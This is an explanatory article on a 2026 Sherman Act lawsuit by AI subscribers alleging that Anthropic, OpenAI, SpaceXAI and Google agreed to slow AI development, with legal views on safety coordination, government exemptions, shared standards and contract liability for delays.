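In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. They argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow down for safety, but object to the companies arranging it privately. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*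 (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Public support for the same idea from several executives is weaker evidence of an agreement than a document setting out what each company will do.

Developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or a way to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Existing law may already allow more than the companies assume. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that they can work together on safety in several ways without a waiver.

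Lawyers also disagree about the slowdown itself. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes former Justice Department official David Lawrence, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies should have emphasised shared safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence of them.

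A shared safety standard can do harm if it discourages companies from exceeding it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that jointly adopted a 20-day test would run a similar risk if they also agreed not to test for longer.

A waiting period set by law avoids most of these difficulties, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing among themselves. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for such a rule. A legally required wait might excuse a late delivery if the contract exempts delays beyond the supplier's control, although a supplier that signed after the law took effect should have allowed for the wait. A developer that joined a voluntary slowdown would probably still owe its customers the delay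 penalty, because the delay was within its control.
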